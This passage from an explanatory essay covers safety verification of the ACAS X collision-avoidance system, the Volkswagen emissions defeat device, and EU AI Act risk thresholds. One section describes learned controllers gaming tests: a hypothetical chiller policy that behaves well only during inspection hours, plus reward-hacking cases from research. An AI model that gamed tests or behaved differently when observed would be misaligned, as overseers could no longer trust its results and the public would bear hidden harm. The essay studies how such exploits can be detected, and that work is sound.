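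That is 2,500 times as many hours as the radar data covered. The extra hours make the estimates more precise but can't add kinds of behavior absent from the original data. The standard simulated pilot always takes exactly 5 seconds to respond to the first advice and 2.5 seconds to respond to the second. EUROCONTROL therefore ran other tests in which one of two pilots ignored the advice, as happened before a fatal collision over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002. In those tests, ACAS X reduced the risk by about 47 percent compared with TCAS, a larger reduction than when both pilots followed the advice.

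Testers can also search for failures directly. *Adaptive Stress Testing* used reinforcement learning to train a tester for prototypes of ACAS X, not to train ACAS X itself. The method looks for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a near collision. It is good at finding weaknesses, but some may remain even if it finds none.

Flight tests check whether the simulation resembles reality. In two rounds of tests, the developers flew 279 scripted encounters, keeping the aircraft safely apart throughout. They found several performance problems and used the data to correct the simulation. By the rule of three, even 279 perfect results would have ruled out only failure rates above about 1 percent, and scripted encounters aren't a random sample. Airline pilots later used the system for nine months across the United States, which led to changes in its traffic warnings and tracking.

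Testing continues after release. Each time TCAS or ACAS X advises a pilot to maneuver, it broadcasts a report that researchers and regulators can collect. The reports help, but EUROCONTROL mentions two recent faults in TCAS equipment that took more than a year to find and correct.

### Proof, and the counterexamples it found

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, wanted to cover every entry in the table instead of a sample. They worked with the development team on FAA money, and proceeded in three steps:

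1. They derived formulas for safe regions. If the other aircraft is in the safe region for a piece of advice, and the pilot follows that advice, no near collision can happen.
2. They proved this with a theorem prover, software that checks each step of a mathematical argument.
3. They compared the safe regions with the table's advice at 648,591,384,375 grid points.

With a pilot who responds after three seconds, 97.7 percent of the points were either safe or offered the system no safer option. At the other 2.3 percent, about 15 billion points, the advice could lead to a near collision even though the system had a safer option.

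In one counterexample, the two aircraft are 4,000 feet apart and closing at 180 feet per second, so they meet after 22 seconds. The other aircraft is 1,200 feet higher and descending at 50 feet per second, while the pilot's own aircraft climbs at the same rate. If neither changes course, they pass more than 1,000 feet apart vertically. But the table's advice is "do not climb", so the pilot levels off after gaining about 155 feet. The other aircraft descends about 1,110 feet by the time they meet, and they pass only 67 feet apart vertically.

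The main cause was a poor estimate of when the aircraft would meet, which the designers began improving. Millions of simulated encounters could easily have left out this case, or included it without anyone noticing.

The 2.3 percent can't be read as the share of real encounters that would go wrong, because the grid counts common and extremely rare situations equally and has more points where danger is greatest. The analysis may also overstate the danger by assuming that the pilot follows the first advice indefinitely, although ACAS X might correct it a second later. Conversely, a "safe" result could miss real dangers, because the proof assumes perfect sensors and an intruder that flies straight, and the comparison leaves out the costs added in flight and the situations between grid points.

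Later work relaxed some of the earlier assumptions. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) gives a proof that allows the other aircraft to maneuver. Because the safe regions don't depend on a particular table, engineers can reuse them when the cost function changes. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) shows how to carry such a proof over to an equivalent formula.

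### Checking the neural-network version

ACAS Xu, the version for large drones, can also advise turning left or right. Its tables are large, so researchers trained neural networks to approximate them in less memory. According to *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018), the FAA was exploring a version with 45 networks. However, a network could be badly wrong at a point where the table was right.

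Guy Katz and colleagues (not Sydney Katz's team, which wrote the 2025 review) built a program called Reluplex to check these networks. Each unit in such a network outputs zero if its input is negative and passes the input on if it is positive. When the choice of which units output zero is fixed, the whole network is a linear formula, which is easy to check. But 300 units have 2^300 possible combinations, so Reluplex considers a unit's two cases separately only when it has to. It looks for an input in a stated range that violates a given property, such as "if the intruder is far away, don't advise a strong turn". The team proved some of the properties it wanted and found inputs that violated others.

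A proof of this kind covers every input in the range, including those between grid points. The 2018 study used Reluplex to prove that the network couldn't switch to some or all of the wrong answers in 177 regions. But such a proof covers only the properties that somebody thought to write down. It also applies only to single answers, while a collision depends on a series of answers and on how the aircraft respond.

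*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) connects the two by checking networks against a proved model of the aircraft's motion. For level flight, it proved a vertical-advice network safe when the previous advice was "do not climb" or "do not descend". In a separate test on steering an airship, it found that a learned controller did very well on average but was unsafe in large parts of the possible range, because it couldn't handle certain unlikely winds.

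### Aviation's rules for learned functions

ACAS X's table doesn't change in flight, so regulators could approve it much as they approve other software. A learned function is harder to approve, and one that keeps learning is harder still. Jeannin and colleagues suggested comparing ACAS X's final advice with the safe regions and replacing it if necessary.

ASTM F3269, a standard from ASTM International, sets out a general design called run-time assurance. A complex function, which may be a learned controller, flies the aircraft while a simpler monitor checks that the aircraft stays within set bounds. If the aircraft is about to leave them, a switch hands control to a recovery function. Developers must build these three safety parts to conventional safety standards, and the parts don't rely on the complex function being correct.

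Suppose a regulator prohibits a drone from flying above 400 feet. The drone climbs at 10 feet per second. The recovery function needs one second to take over, then slows the climb by 5 feet per second every second. The drone rises 10 feet during the delay and another 10 while slowing down, so the developer calculates that the monitor has to act at 380 feet.

The design doesn't require a frozen policy, so it might allow online learning. But the bounds still depend on assumptions about what the policy can do. If the drone learned to climb at 20 feet per second, it would need 60 feet to stop and would break the limit unless the monitor acted at 340 feet. So the monitor must either use the drone's actual speed or enforce a maximum speed.

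EASA examines the learned function itself. In November 2025 it proposed detailed requirements for AI trustworthiness, covering matters such as training data, testing and human oversight. The proposal follows EASA's 2024 guidance, which covers models that developers train and freeze before approval. That guidance excludes online learning and leaves reinforcement learning for later, so it doesn't clearly cover even a frozen controller trained by RL.

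A joint SAE and EUROCAE committee has been writing a more detailed engineering standard, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, which was still a draft at the end of 2025. Its first edition is meant for models trained offline and frozen before use, so it too excludes online learning. A developer who retrained such a model would have to show that the new version met its requirements before installing it.

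## Diesel emissions: a regulator's limit and a controller that recognised the test

Committees that included industry members set the numbers in ACAS X. For car exhaust, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) itself set a clear, strict and binding limit. Volkswagen still sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States with software designed to cheat on the emissions test, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. People wrote that software by hand and knew what it did, but a learned controller could behave in much the same way without anybody intending it.

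### The limit and the laboratory

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides (NOx), which irritate the lungs and help form smog. EPA's *Laws and Regulations related to Volkswagen Violations* lists a NOx limit of 0.07 grams per mile for the diesel Jetta, measured at 120,000 miles. The previous standard for diesel cars was 1.25 grams per mile. EPA warns that the two programs work differently, so the apparent 18-fold cut is only a rough comparison.

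Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) explain in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* that a manufacturer could place each model in one of eight classes, with limits from zero to 0.20 grams, as long as all the cars it sold averaged no more than 0.07 grams. For example, thirteen cars at 0.02 grams would offset five at 0.20 grams.

To measure emissions, a laboratory puts the car on rollers and a driver follows a fixed pattern of speeds, called a cycle. The main American cycle, FTP-75, is based on a route through Los Angeles. It starts with a cold engine and covers 17.8 kilometers in about 31 minutes, at an average of 34 km/h. Supplementary cycles cover hard acceleration and air conditioning. Even the checks on used cars took place on rollers. A fixed cycle lets regulators compare cars fairly, and because it is published, manufacturers know both what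 they have to achieve and exactly what a test looks like.

### A car with two modes

In its plea agreement with the US Department of Justice, Volkswagen admitted that by about 2006 its supervisors had realized they couldn't build a diesel that met the new limit and attracted enough American customers. Engineers instead wrote software that recognized the published driving cycles. During a test the car ran in a mode that met the limit, and otherwise it ran in a mode with much weaker emission controls. According to EPA's violation notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the software detected a test from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running, and the air pressure.

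The larger 3.0-liter engines cleaned their exhaust with a urea solution and injected less of it on the road than during tests. Full treatment would have required either more frequent refills or a bigger tank, which would have left less trunk space. These drawbacks were part of the limit's shadow price, which Volkswagen knew far better than EPA did.

In 2012, parts began to fail in Volkswagen customers' cars, and engineers suspected that some cars were staying in test mode on the road, which strained the exhaust system. They changed the software so that the car started in road mode and switched to test mode only when it detected a test. They also added a check on steering wheel movement to make detection more reliable, since drivers don't steer during a test on rollers. Volkswagen installed the new software in older cars too, and told owners and regulators that the update was an improvement.

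American law already banned this. Manufacturers had to disclose to EPA, and justify, every feature that sensed something like temperature or speed and adjusted the emission controls in response. A feature that weakened the controls in normal driving was an illegal "defeat device" unless an exception applied, such as protecting the engine from damage. According to the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT, 2016), European law defined the exceptions in effectively the same way but differed on how manufacturers obtained them and on the penalties for hiding such features. The American disclosure rule was sensible, but it relied on manufacturers to report their own cheating.

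### The same city, off the rollers

ICCT, a research organization, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure three diesel cars on Californian roads. Their report doesn't name the cars, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies the two worst as Volkswagens, cars A and B below. The limit in metric units is 0.043 grams per kilometer. The table gives average emissions in the same units, with multiples of the limit in brackets:

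| Route | Car A | Car B | Car C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, FTP-75 | 0.022 (0.5) | 0.016 (0.4) | – |
| Highway, Los Angeles | 0.614 (14) | 0.344 (8) | 0.048 (1.1) |
| City, Los Angeles | 0.989 (23) | 0.809 (19) | 0.070 (1.6) |
| Hills near Los Angeles | 1.505 (35) | 0.671 (16) | 0.409 (10) |
| City, San Diego | 1.480 (34) | 0.675 (16) | – |
| City, San Francisco | – | 0.815 (19) | 0.053 (1.2) |

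Thompson and colleagues summarize these results as 15 to 35 times the limit for car A and 5 to 20 times for car B. They describe car C as at or below the limit except in the hills, although its other averages were slightly above the limit.

The Los Angeles city route gives the clearest comparison because it follows essentially the same roads that the laboratory cycle came from. Car A emitted 45 times as much there as in the laboratory, and car B about 50 times as much. Differences in test conditions and instruments come nowhere near explaining these gaps. The laboratory test included a cold start, which normally makes emissions worse, while the road tests began with warm engines. In a side-by-side laboratory check, the portable instruments read lower than the laboratory's own, at 0.015 compared with 0.018. The people and equipment on board made car A only about 9 percent heavier than in a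 certification test.

Thompson and colleagues suggested that car B's catalyst might be too small, or that the car might be saving urea. They didn't accuse anyone of cheating, and they took the good laboratory results as further confirmation that both cars were working as intended. That was reasonable at the time, but it shows how much a passed test can affect how people interpret other evidence.

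Volkswagen learned of the results in March 2014 and spent well over a year offering regulators false explanations and supposed fixes. The California Air Resources Board (CARB), working with EPA, ran more tests and asked increasingly specific questions. The regulators threatened to withhold approval of the 2016 models. In August 2015 a Volkswagen employee disobeyed instructions and told CARB that the cars treated their exhaust differently on the rollers.

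### When the test stands in for the goal

*The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, 2017) argues that performance standards work poorly when regulators can't adequately define, measure or monitor the result they want. A shorter version, The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, distinguishes several ways a standard can fail. A firm can commit fraud, as Volkswagen did. It can also "teach to the test", meeting the letter of the standard in whatever way suits it best, which may do little for the standard's purpose. Or the regulator may have left something out of the standard. Early American air bags passed the required crash test, which used dummies the size of an average man, but turned out to endanger children and smaller adults.

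Coglianese and Nash's *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation* compares the Volkswagen case with an earlier diesel case, EPA's 1998 action against the leading makers of truck engines, which ended in an $83 million settlement. By 2014, heavy trucks had to meet emission limits on the road as well as in the laboratory, but no such requirement covered cars.

New Zealand's building rules failed for nearly the opposite reason. *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (May, 2004) describes how the Building Act of 1991 replaced detailed rules with broad objectives and let builders find cheaper ways of meeting them. Many builders used new kinds of exterior cladding that let water in. Reports suggested that up to 18,000 homes leaked, along with many apartment buildings.

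Nobody could have caught this by checking a number in the code. An official review found that the code had no performance objective for providing shelter and too little detail about keeping out moisture. The Act also didn't require inspections during construction. Developers could get their certificate from the local authority or from a private certifier, whose certificate the authority had to accept. Many certifiers had little training, and neither they nor the authorities could judge the new cladding. A developer who expected trouble from one checker could go to another or build in a more lenient district.

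Coglianese lists six dimensions along which performance standards vary. The two cases differ on nearly all of them:

| Dimension | American NOx limit | New Zealand's building code |
|---|---|---|
| How specific the required result is | 0.07 grams per mile | Broad objectives, with little detail on moisture |
| How close it is to the real goal | Exhaust from one car, standing in for clean air | Health and safety, but nothing on shelter |
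| How somebody determines performance | Published cycles on rollers | The judgment of an authority or private certifier |
| What the required result is based on | Air quality targets | General aims of the Act |
| Who has to comply | Large manufacturers | Builders and developers of all sizes |
| Who must prove compliance | The manufacturer, to EPA | The developer, to a certifier it could choose |

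In both cases the regulated firm had to prove its own compliance, and nobody independent checked the proof well enough. Making the firm prove compliance is often sensible, since it knows the product best, but how well this works depends on how well the regulator can challenge the firm's evidence.

May argues that weak accountability, rather than performance standards as such, turned New Zealand's cladding problems into a crisis by letting them grow for years. Vancouver and parts of the United States had similar trouble under prescriptive rules, but noticed sooner and changed their codes. May's argument depends on what would have happened under other rules, so it's hard to test. The Regulatory Review's *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards* puts more weight on the standard itself, which covered durability and stability but not weatherproofing. The two explanations are compatible,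 because a good inspector might have noticed the gap.

### Testing on the road

Before the scandal, a European working group had picked out two promising ways to improve its tests: random driving cycles in the laboratory, or portable instruments on the road. Random cycles would have defeated software that looked for one known pattern of speeds, but not the steering wheel check, because a car on rollers still goes straight. Road tests remove both the known speed pattern and the unturned steering wheel, so software can't use either to recognise a test.

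Europe chose the road and began in 2017. Because traffic, weather and portable instruments all add variation, it multiplied the laboratory limit by a conformity factor. The laboratory limit for diesel cars was 80 milligrams of NOx per kilometer, so the road limits were:

| New models from | Conformity factor | Road limit (mg/km) |
|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | 2.1 | 168 |
| January 2020 | 1.43 | 114 |
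| September 2023 | 1.1 | 88 |

Car B's best result in California, 344 mg/km on the highway, would have exceeded even the loosest of these limits. Car C would have met the strictest one everywhere except in the hills. Even a road test excludes some driving, and manufacturers know what it excludes. A European test wouldn't have included the hill route, because it climbs about 1,000 meters in 59 kilometers and the rules allow at most 1,200 meters of climbing per 100 kilometers.

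A factor of 2.1 more than doubled the limit in practice. It allowed for far more than instrument error, to give manufacturers time to adapt. Paris, Brussels and Madrid sued, arguing that the European Commission had no power to loosen a limit set by the EU's legislators. A lower court agreed in 2018, but the EU's highest court overturned the ruling in 2022 because the cities weren't entitled to sue, and did not decide whether the Commission had that power. Whoever sets the tolerance for a test also sets part of the limit, as BCOOLER's developers did with their safety margin.

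In the United States, EPA told manufacturers within a week of its first violation notice that it would add screening for defeat devices. NACS's *EPA Will Road Test All New Vehicles to Check Emissions* (2015) reported that the agency would no longer rely only on laboratory tests. It was hard to say how much cheating remained undetected, and ICCT (2020) still listed unidentified defeat devices among the things more road data might reveal.

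Checks of this kind can be cheap. The West Virginia project received about $69,000, according to Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the engineers, who also says luck played a major role. Volkswagen agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion for civil claims, on top of its settlements over the cars. A wider survey, ICCT (2014), covered 15 diesel cars and 97 trips in about 140 hours of driving. Repairing cars already sold took much longer. EPA approved the first modification in January 2017 and was still approving others in July 2018. It rejected Volkswagen's proposal for one group of Passats.

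Europe's road tests appear to have reduced emissions. Roadside sensors in European cities have generally recorded less NOx from diesel cars approved under the new tests than from earlier ones. The older cars are still a problem. ICCT (2019) reports possible defeat devices that reduced exhaust treatment at outdoor temperatures around 12°C, well below laboratory test temperatures, or after the engine had run for some time. These are suspicions based on how the cars behaved, and a manufacturer may say that a setting protects the engine.

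### How a policy can learn to pass

A learned controller can behave as if it had a test detector even if no engineer wrote one. Suppose the chiller from the beginning has a limit of 2 degrees above target in every hour, but an inspector reads the thermometer only from nine to ten each morning, and the developer trains the controller with a penalty based on those readings. If the controller can see the clock, the best policy is to run the chiller hard for that hour and gently for the other 23. This saves 9.83 dollars an hour instead of 6 and passes every inspection, while the rooms average 3.9 degrees above target. The developer may have thought it natural to train on the official measurement.

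In most documented cases in physical control, a policy exploits a flawed measurement or simulator, as BCOOLER may have done with its master temperature sensor.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained policies to drive some of the cars in a simulated highway merge. The reward was the average speed of traffic, as a stand-in for short journeys. Small neural networks learned to merge. Larger ones learned to stop on the ramp, which kept the more numerous highway cars moving fast and left the stopped car stuck. Average speed rose, but so did average journey time. A limit or reward that works for one controller can therefore fail when the developer installs a more capable one.

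Policies also exploit errors in simulated physics. In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), OpenAI trained agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulator. Some learned to climb onto a box and ride it across the floor, because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when their feet weren't on the ground. A real robot couldn't move this way. In 2017, DeepMind trained a simulated robot arm to stack one toy brick on another. Part of its reward depended on the height of the brick's underside, and it learned to turn the brick upside down.

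These examples are weaker evidence than the Volkswagen case in one respect, because none of them involved a controller that recognized an official inspection and changed its behavior. They show that training can produce a controller that exploits a gap between a measurement and its purpose. Training could also produce one that recognizes inspections, provided the controller could distinguish them from normal operation and was rewarded for behaving differently during them.

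The difference between fraud and a learned exploit affects detection as well as blame. Volkswagen's engineers raised objections in 2006, supervisors ordered documents destroyed in 2012, and an employee finally told the truth. A learned policy that exploits a test leaves no such evidence, and its developer may sincerely deny that anything is wrong. Inspecting the software also helps less. In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues analyzed the code in the cars' engine computers and worked out how the defeat devices operated. A neural network usually has no line of code that checks for a test.

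Disclosure rules would need rethinking for the same reason. A learned engine controller might continuously sense temperature, speed and engine time, and adjust the emission controls in response to all of them. Under the American definition, the whole policy would arguably be one feature that the manufacturer had to justify. The regulator would learn little from a list of inputs about how the policy uses them.

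Road testing carries over better, because it doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. "Dynamometer testing is just not enough anymore," said Kirill Levchenko, one of Contag's co-authors, in a UC San Diego news release. For the chiller, the inspector could pick a random hour each day and read a thermometer that isn't connected to the controller. A controller that overheated the rooms in one hour out of ten would have about a 4 percent chance of passing 30 such checks (0.9^30). If it overheated them in one hour out of a thousand, it would pass 97 percent of the time, so random checks are unlikely to catch rare failures.

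As with the Los Angeles route, an inspector can also find a day in ordinary service that resembles the official test and compare the results. A large gap would justify investigation even before anyone could explain it. For this, the regulator needs either the operator's records or its own sensors, and the authority to withhold approval of the next version while it waits for an explanation.

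## The EU AI Act: thresholds chosen by the developer

EPA gave Volkswagen a number, and Volkswagen evaded it. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, gives the developer of a learned controller no number at all. If the controller counts as high-risk, the developer must choose thresholds, test against them and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. For infrastructure such as water and power supply, the developer also certifies its own work. (The Act calls the developer the "provider" and the operator the "deployer".)

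These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) postponed them, mainly because the supporting standards and national authorities weren't ready. It also changed the definition that determines which controllers the duties will cover.

### Which controllers are high-risk

A controller can fall into the Act's high-risk category in two ways. The first is through a use listed in Annex III, such as being intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The second is by being a safety component of a product that already has EU safety rules, such as a lift, gas appliance or pressure equipment, if that product needs a third-party safety assessment.

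| Route | Example | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed use (Annex III) | Safety component in a water supply | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated product (Annex I) | Safety component in a gas boiler | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Machinery, including industrial robots, used to belong to the second group. The European Commission must now write matching AI requirements into the separate machinery rules, and these must apply by August 2028.

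The new duties don't apply to controllers already on the market unless their design changes significantly. This exemption covers a whole product model, so a developer that lawfully sells one unit in November 2027 can keep selling identical ones afterwards. A controller with a frozen policy easily meets this condition. Retraining a policy may change every weight in the network but leave its structure the same, and it is unclear from the amendments whether that is a change of design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

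Both routes depend on the term "safety component". Under the amended definition, a component qualifies in either of two ways:

- Its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of persons or property.
- Its failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of persons or property.

Under Article 6, AI used solely for non-safety aspects of functions such as performance optimization or automation is now not a safety component. The article's next paragraph makes an exception for any system whose failure would endanger health and safety.

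### A waterworks with separate interlocks

Suppose a learned controller runs the pumps at a town's waterworks and is rewarded for saving electricity. It has a pressure limit of 8 bar. A mechanical relief valve opens at 10 bar, and an independent interlock stops the pumps if the water contains too much chlorine.

The controller doesn't qualify in the first way, because its purpose is to save electricity. The developer has some control over whether a system qualifies this way, because the amendments define the system's purpose as what the developer intends it to do.

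The second way is harder to judge. The developer can argue that a failure endangers no one, because the relief valve opens if the controller drives the pressure too high. A critic could answer that relief valves sometimes stick. The definition doesn't specify whether to count other protective equipment, or how likely the harm must be. Japan's guidelines for chemical plants are clearer, because they explicitly let the owner count reliable independent safety systems.

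A recital in the original Act favors the developer. It describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people but aren't necessary for the infrastructure to function, such as water pressure monitoring. The pump controller is necessary for the waterworks to function, so it doesn't fit that description. But recitals only help interpret the articles and can't override them.

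A better argument for the critic than sticking valves is that a controller could endanger people by repeatedly triggering its interlocks, even if every interlock worked. An interlock that stops the pumps protects the pipes but leaves the town, including its hospital and fire brigade, without water. Similarly, a trip that saves a power plant's turbine also removes electricity from the grid. Germany's solar inverters endangered the grid by disconnecting as designed. Separate interlocks weaken the case for calling such a controller high-risk, but they aren't decisive for water and power.

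Several controllers described earlier would probably fall outside the category if they ran in Europe. Annex III doesn't list cooling a shopping center or distilling butadiene, though the distillation controller might still count as a safety component of pressure equipment. The village microgrid controller is more likely to qualify, because Annex III lists electricity supply and a bad decision could leave homes without power in winter.

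### Where the developer chooses

The Act takes its approach from European product safety rules, as *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* explains. These rules state the result a product must achieve and leave the technical details to standards. Three of the Act's articles show what this means for a threshold.

Article 9 is largely a management-based rule. The developer must identify and reduce foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse. Before sale, it must test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. Because the thresholds must be defined in advance, the developer should not be able to move them after seeing the results. It doesn't have to disclose them to anyone outside the company before testing, but it must keep dated and signed test reports, which would help an inspector check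 whether the thresholds were set before the tests.

Article 9 requires that the remaining risk be "judged to be acceptable". The phrase doesn't specify who makes this judgment, but the duty falls on the developer, so the developer makes the first judgment, and often the only one before the controller goes into use.

**Article 15** requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" throughout the system's life. Accuracy here means how well the system does its job, which for a controller could include how often it stays within its limits. The developer must declare this level, and how it was measured, in the instructions for use. A declared violation rate would have shown BCOOLER's facility managers how the developers' safety margin affected their 45°F limit.

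The same article requires developers of systems that keep learning after sale to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. A controller can get into such a loop without any human prejudice. If it wrongly predicts that a certain pump setting will cause high pressure, it avoids that setting and never collects the data that would correct the mistake. Deliberate experiments like BCOOLER's can break the loop, but they risk exceeding a limit. The Act doesn't set a numerical limit for either risk.

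Under **Article 43**, the developer of a critical infrastructure system proves compliance through "internal control", which means that it checks its own quality system, design process and technical documentation without an outside body. A regulated product follows the procedure in its own safety law. If that law lets a manufacturer avoid outside assessment by following approved standards, the manufacturer may do so only if it also follows approved standards or specifications for all of the AI Act's high-risk requirements.

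A substantial modification requires a new assessment. But if a system keeps learning, changes that the developer planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. The developer of the waterworks controller could, for example, document this plan:

1. The controller retrains every night on the latest data.
2. The new policy runs through a fixed set of simulated days.
3. If it breaks the pressure limit more often than a stated rate, the old policy stays in place.

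Nightly retraining would then need no new assessment. Similarly, the American regulator approves a method for calculating reactor limits instead of approving each limit. For a European waterworks, however, the developer writes the plan, chooses the rate in step 3 and assesses both itself.

### What operators and authorities can still do

The operator must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. If the operator has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must stop using the system and inform the developer and the authorities. The operator can also choose a stricter pressure limit if the developer has provided that setting.

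An operator that goes beyond those settings risks taking over the developer's legal duties, which happens if it modifies the system substantially. The 2026 amendments make this somewhat more practical by requiring the original developer to provide documentation, known failure modes, and technical access for testing. A company that builds a controller for its own plant, as Meta did for its data centers, has both the developer's and the operator's duties from the start.

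National authorities don't approve the threshold before sale, but they can overrule it afterwards if they have a reason to examine it. They can demand the documentation, investigate, and order a correction or withdrawal. They can act even against a compliant system if it endangers people. Fines for breaking the high-risk rules can reach 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for smaller companies, whichever is lower).

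### Standards that may not contain numbers

The missing numbers could come from harmonized standards, which translate legal requirements into technical specifications, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write them at the Commission's request. Developers don't have to follow these standards, but a system that conforms to one is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers.

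The first harmonized standard for the AI Act is EN 18286, on quality management. According to Digital Policy Alert, the standards bodies adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable on 14 October. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as not specific to any sector. A standard like this can cover how a developer organizes its work, but not how often a waterworks controller may let the pressure exceed 8 bar.

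A more relevant standard, the draft prEN 18229-2, covers accuracy and robustness. It had not been published when EN 18286 appeared in July 2026. In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) expect it to explain how to select and validate measures of accuracy without giving acceptable levels. They argue this is because European standards bodies tend to avoid hard value judgments, high-risk uses are too varied for common levels, and scientists don't agree on acceptable error rates.

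Narrower standards are more likely to supply numbers, as IEC 61508 already does for safety functions and ISO 8528-1 for generators. The European Parliament and Council have told the Commission to request standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and existing product rules together. A standard for one kind of equipment, such as pressure vessels, could include a maximum violation rate, though it is not required to.

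The standards bodies' procedures also matter because their documents will shape what counts as compliance. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional procedure that lets the bodies skip the final vote on a draft that does well in the consultation and leave the comments for the next version. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness about the process.

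### Four choices behind "appropriate"

Until a standard supplies a number, a developer has to work out for itself what "appropriate" accuracy means. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues break this into four choices, using software that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. The right-hand column applies the same choices to the waterworks:

| Choice | Melanoma detector | Waterworks controller |
|---|---|---|
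| What to measure | Share of all answers that are right, or share of cancers found | Share of hours within the limit, or highest pressure reached |
| How to balance several measures | Missed cancers against false alarms | High pressure against interruptions in supply |
| How to measure them | Which patients are in the test data | Which weather, demand and faults the simulator includes |
| What level is enough | As good as an average dermatologist, or the best one | As good as the old controller, or better |

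The choice of metric can make a threshold meaningless. Melanoma is so rare that software which never reports it could be right more than 99 percent of the time. A controller that stays within its pressure limit for 99.8 percent of hours still exceeds it for about 17.5 hours a year, and the percentage doesn't show whether the excess was 0.1 bar or 5.

Combining measures into one score can hide a bad result behind a good one, so Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest reporting them separately. Each measure then needs its own threshold, and someone still has to decide which thresholds should be strict.

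The threshold's effect also depends on how the developer treats uncertainty. Suppose the developer sets a limit of 1 violation in 10,000 days, simulates 100,000 days and finds 6 violations. The average is 0.6 in 10,000, which is within the limit. But with so few violations, the true rate in the simulator could plausibly be higher, and the 95 percent upper bound of about 1.2 in 10,000 exceeds the limit. Article 9 lets the developer choose the confidence level as well as the threshold, whereas the American standard for reactor trip settings specifies the confidence it requires.

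A natural way to choose the threshold is to compare the system with whatever it replaces, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues show that the answer depends on the system's role. Software that replaces a dermatologist should arguably outperform one, while software that only helps decide whom the dermatologist sees first might not need to. For an entirely new task, the developer has nothing to compare the system with and must decide directly how much harm is tolerable.

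They conclude that uniform thresholds cannot work because high-risk uses vary so much. That is convincing for the Act as a whole, which also covers exam grading and job applications, but uniform thresholds could work for narrower groups of equipment, such as solar inverters on one grid.

### Who should judge what is acceptable

In *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, Fabian Teichmann of the London School of Economics offers a way to limit the developer's discretion. Teichmann interprets "acceptable" through the safety engineering principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Under this principle, a developer must keep adding protection until the next measure would cost grossly more than the risk reduction is worth. If a cheap second pressure sensor would prevent a serious failure, leaving it out isn't acceptable. The standard also tightens over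 time, because developers have to keep up with the state of the art.

The Act's own wording may be stricter than a test of reasonable practicability. It requires developers to eliminate or reduce risks through design "as far as technically feasible", and some measures are technically feasible but too expensive to be reasonably practicable. Teichmann treats the two tests as much the same, and authorities may apply them that way, but a court could disagree.

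Teichmann gives the example of an AI system that balances the load on a power grid but has a very rare fault that could cause an outage. The fault isn't acceptable if similar systems elsewhere have solved the problem, but if nobody knows how to solve it, the developer could argue that it has done all it can. This test measures the developer's effort better than the danger, since a risk that nobody can reduce may still be too large. Teichmann accepts this elsewhere, writing that a system shouldn't go into use if its risk remains unacceptable despite the best available measures. But this principle doesn't specify how much risk is unacceptable, so somebody still has to set the threshold.

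The main objection to the Act's approach is that a private company decides how much risk the public bears. The developer gains from a looser limit, but people who live beside the water main don't buy the controller and may never see its instructions for use. The committees behind ACAS X at least included pilots' unions, though not passenger representatives, whereas nobody outside the company has to look at a waterworks controller's threshold before it is sold.

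Defenders of this approach can answer that only the developer knows the system well enough to set the thresholds. The developer knows how the policy was trained, where the simulator is weak and which tests went badly. A regulator without that knowledge could easily pick a threshold that doesn't suit the plant. The developer also has to justify its choice in writing, so an authority can later challenge it.

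Letting the developer choose the thresholds suits the factual questions better than the value judgments. The developer can probably best estimate how often the controller will exceed 8 bar, though the water company knows more about how high pressure affects its old pipes. Neither has any special knowledge of how many burst mains the public should accept. Written justifications help only if someone competent reads them, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that outside assessors may lack the access and resources to do so.

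### One violation in 10,000 days

Suppose the developer declares that its controller will exceed the pressure limit on at most 1 day in 10,000. To support that claim from experience, the developer would need about 30,000 days without a violation, by the rule of three, or 82 years at one waterworks. Most of the evidence before the first sale therefore has to come from a simulator.

If the true rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 and violations at different plants are independent, the results are:

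| | One plant | 5,000 plants |
|---|---|---|
| Average time between violations | 27 years | 2 days |
| Expected violations per year | 0.04 | 183 |
| Chance of at least one in a year | 3.6% | Practically 100% |
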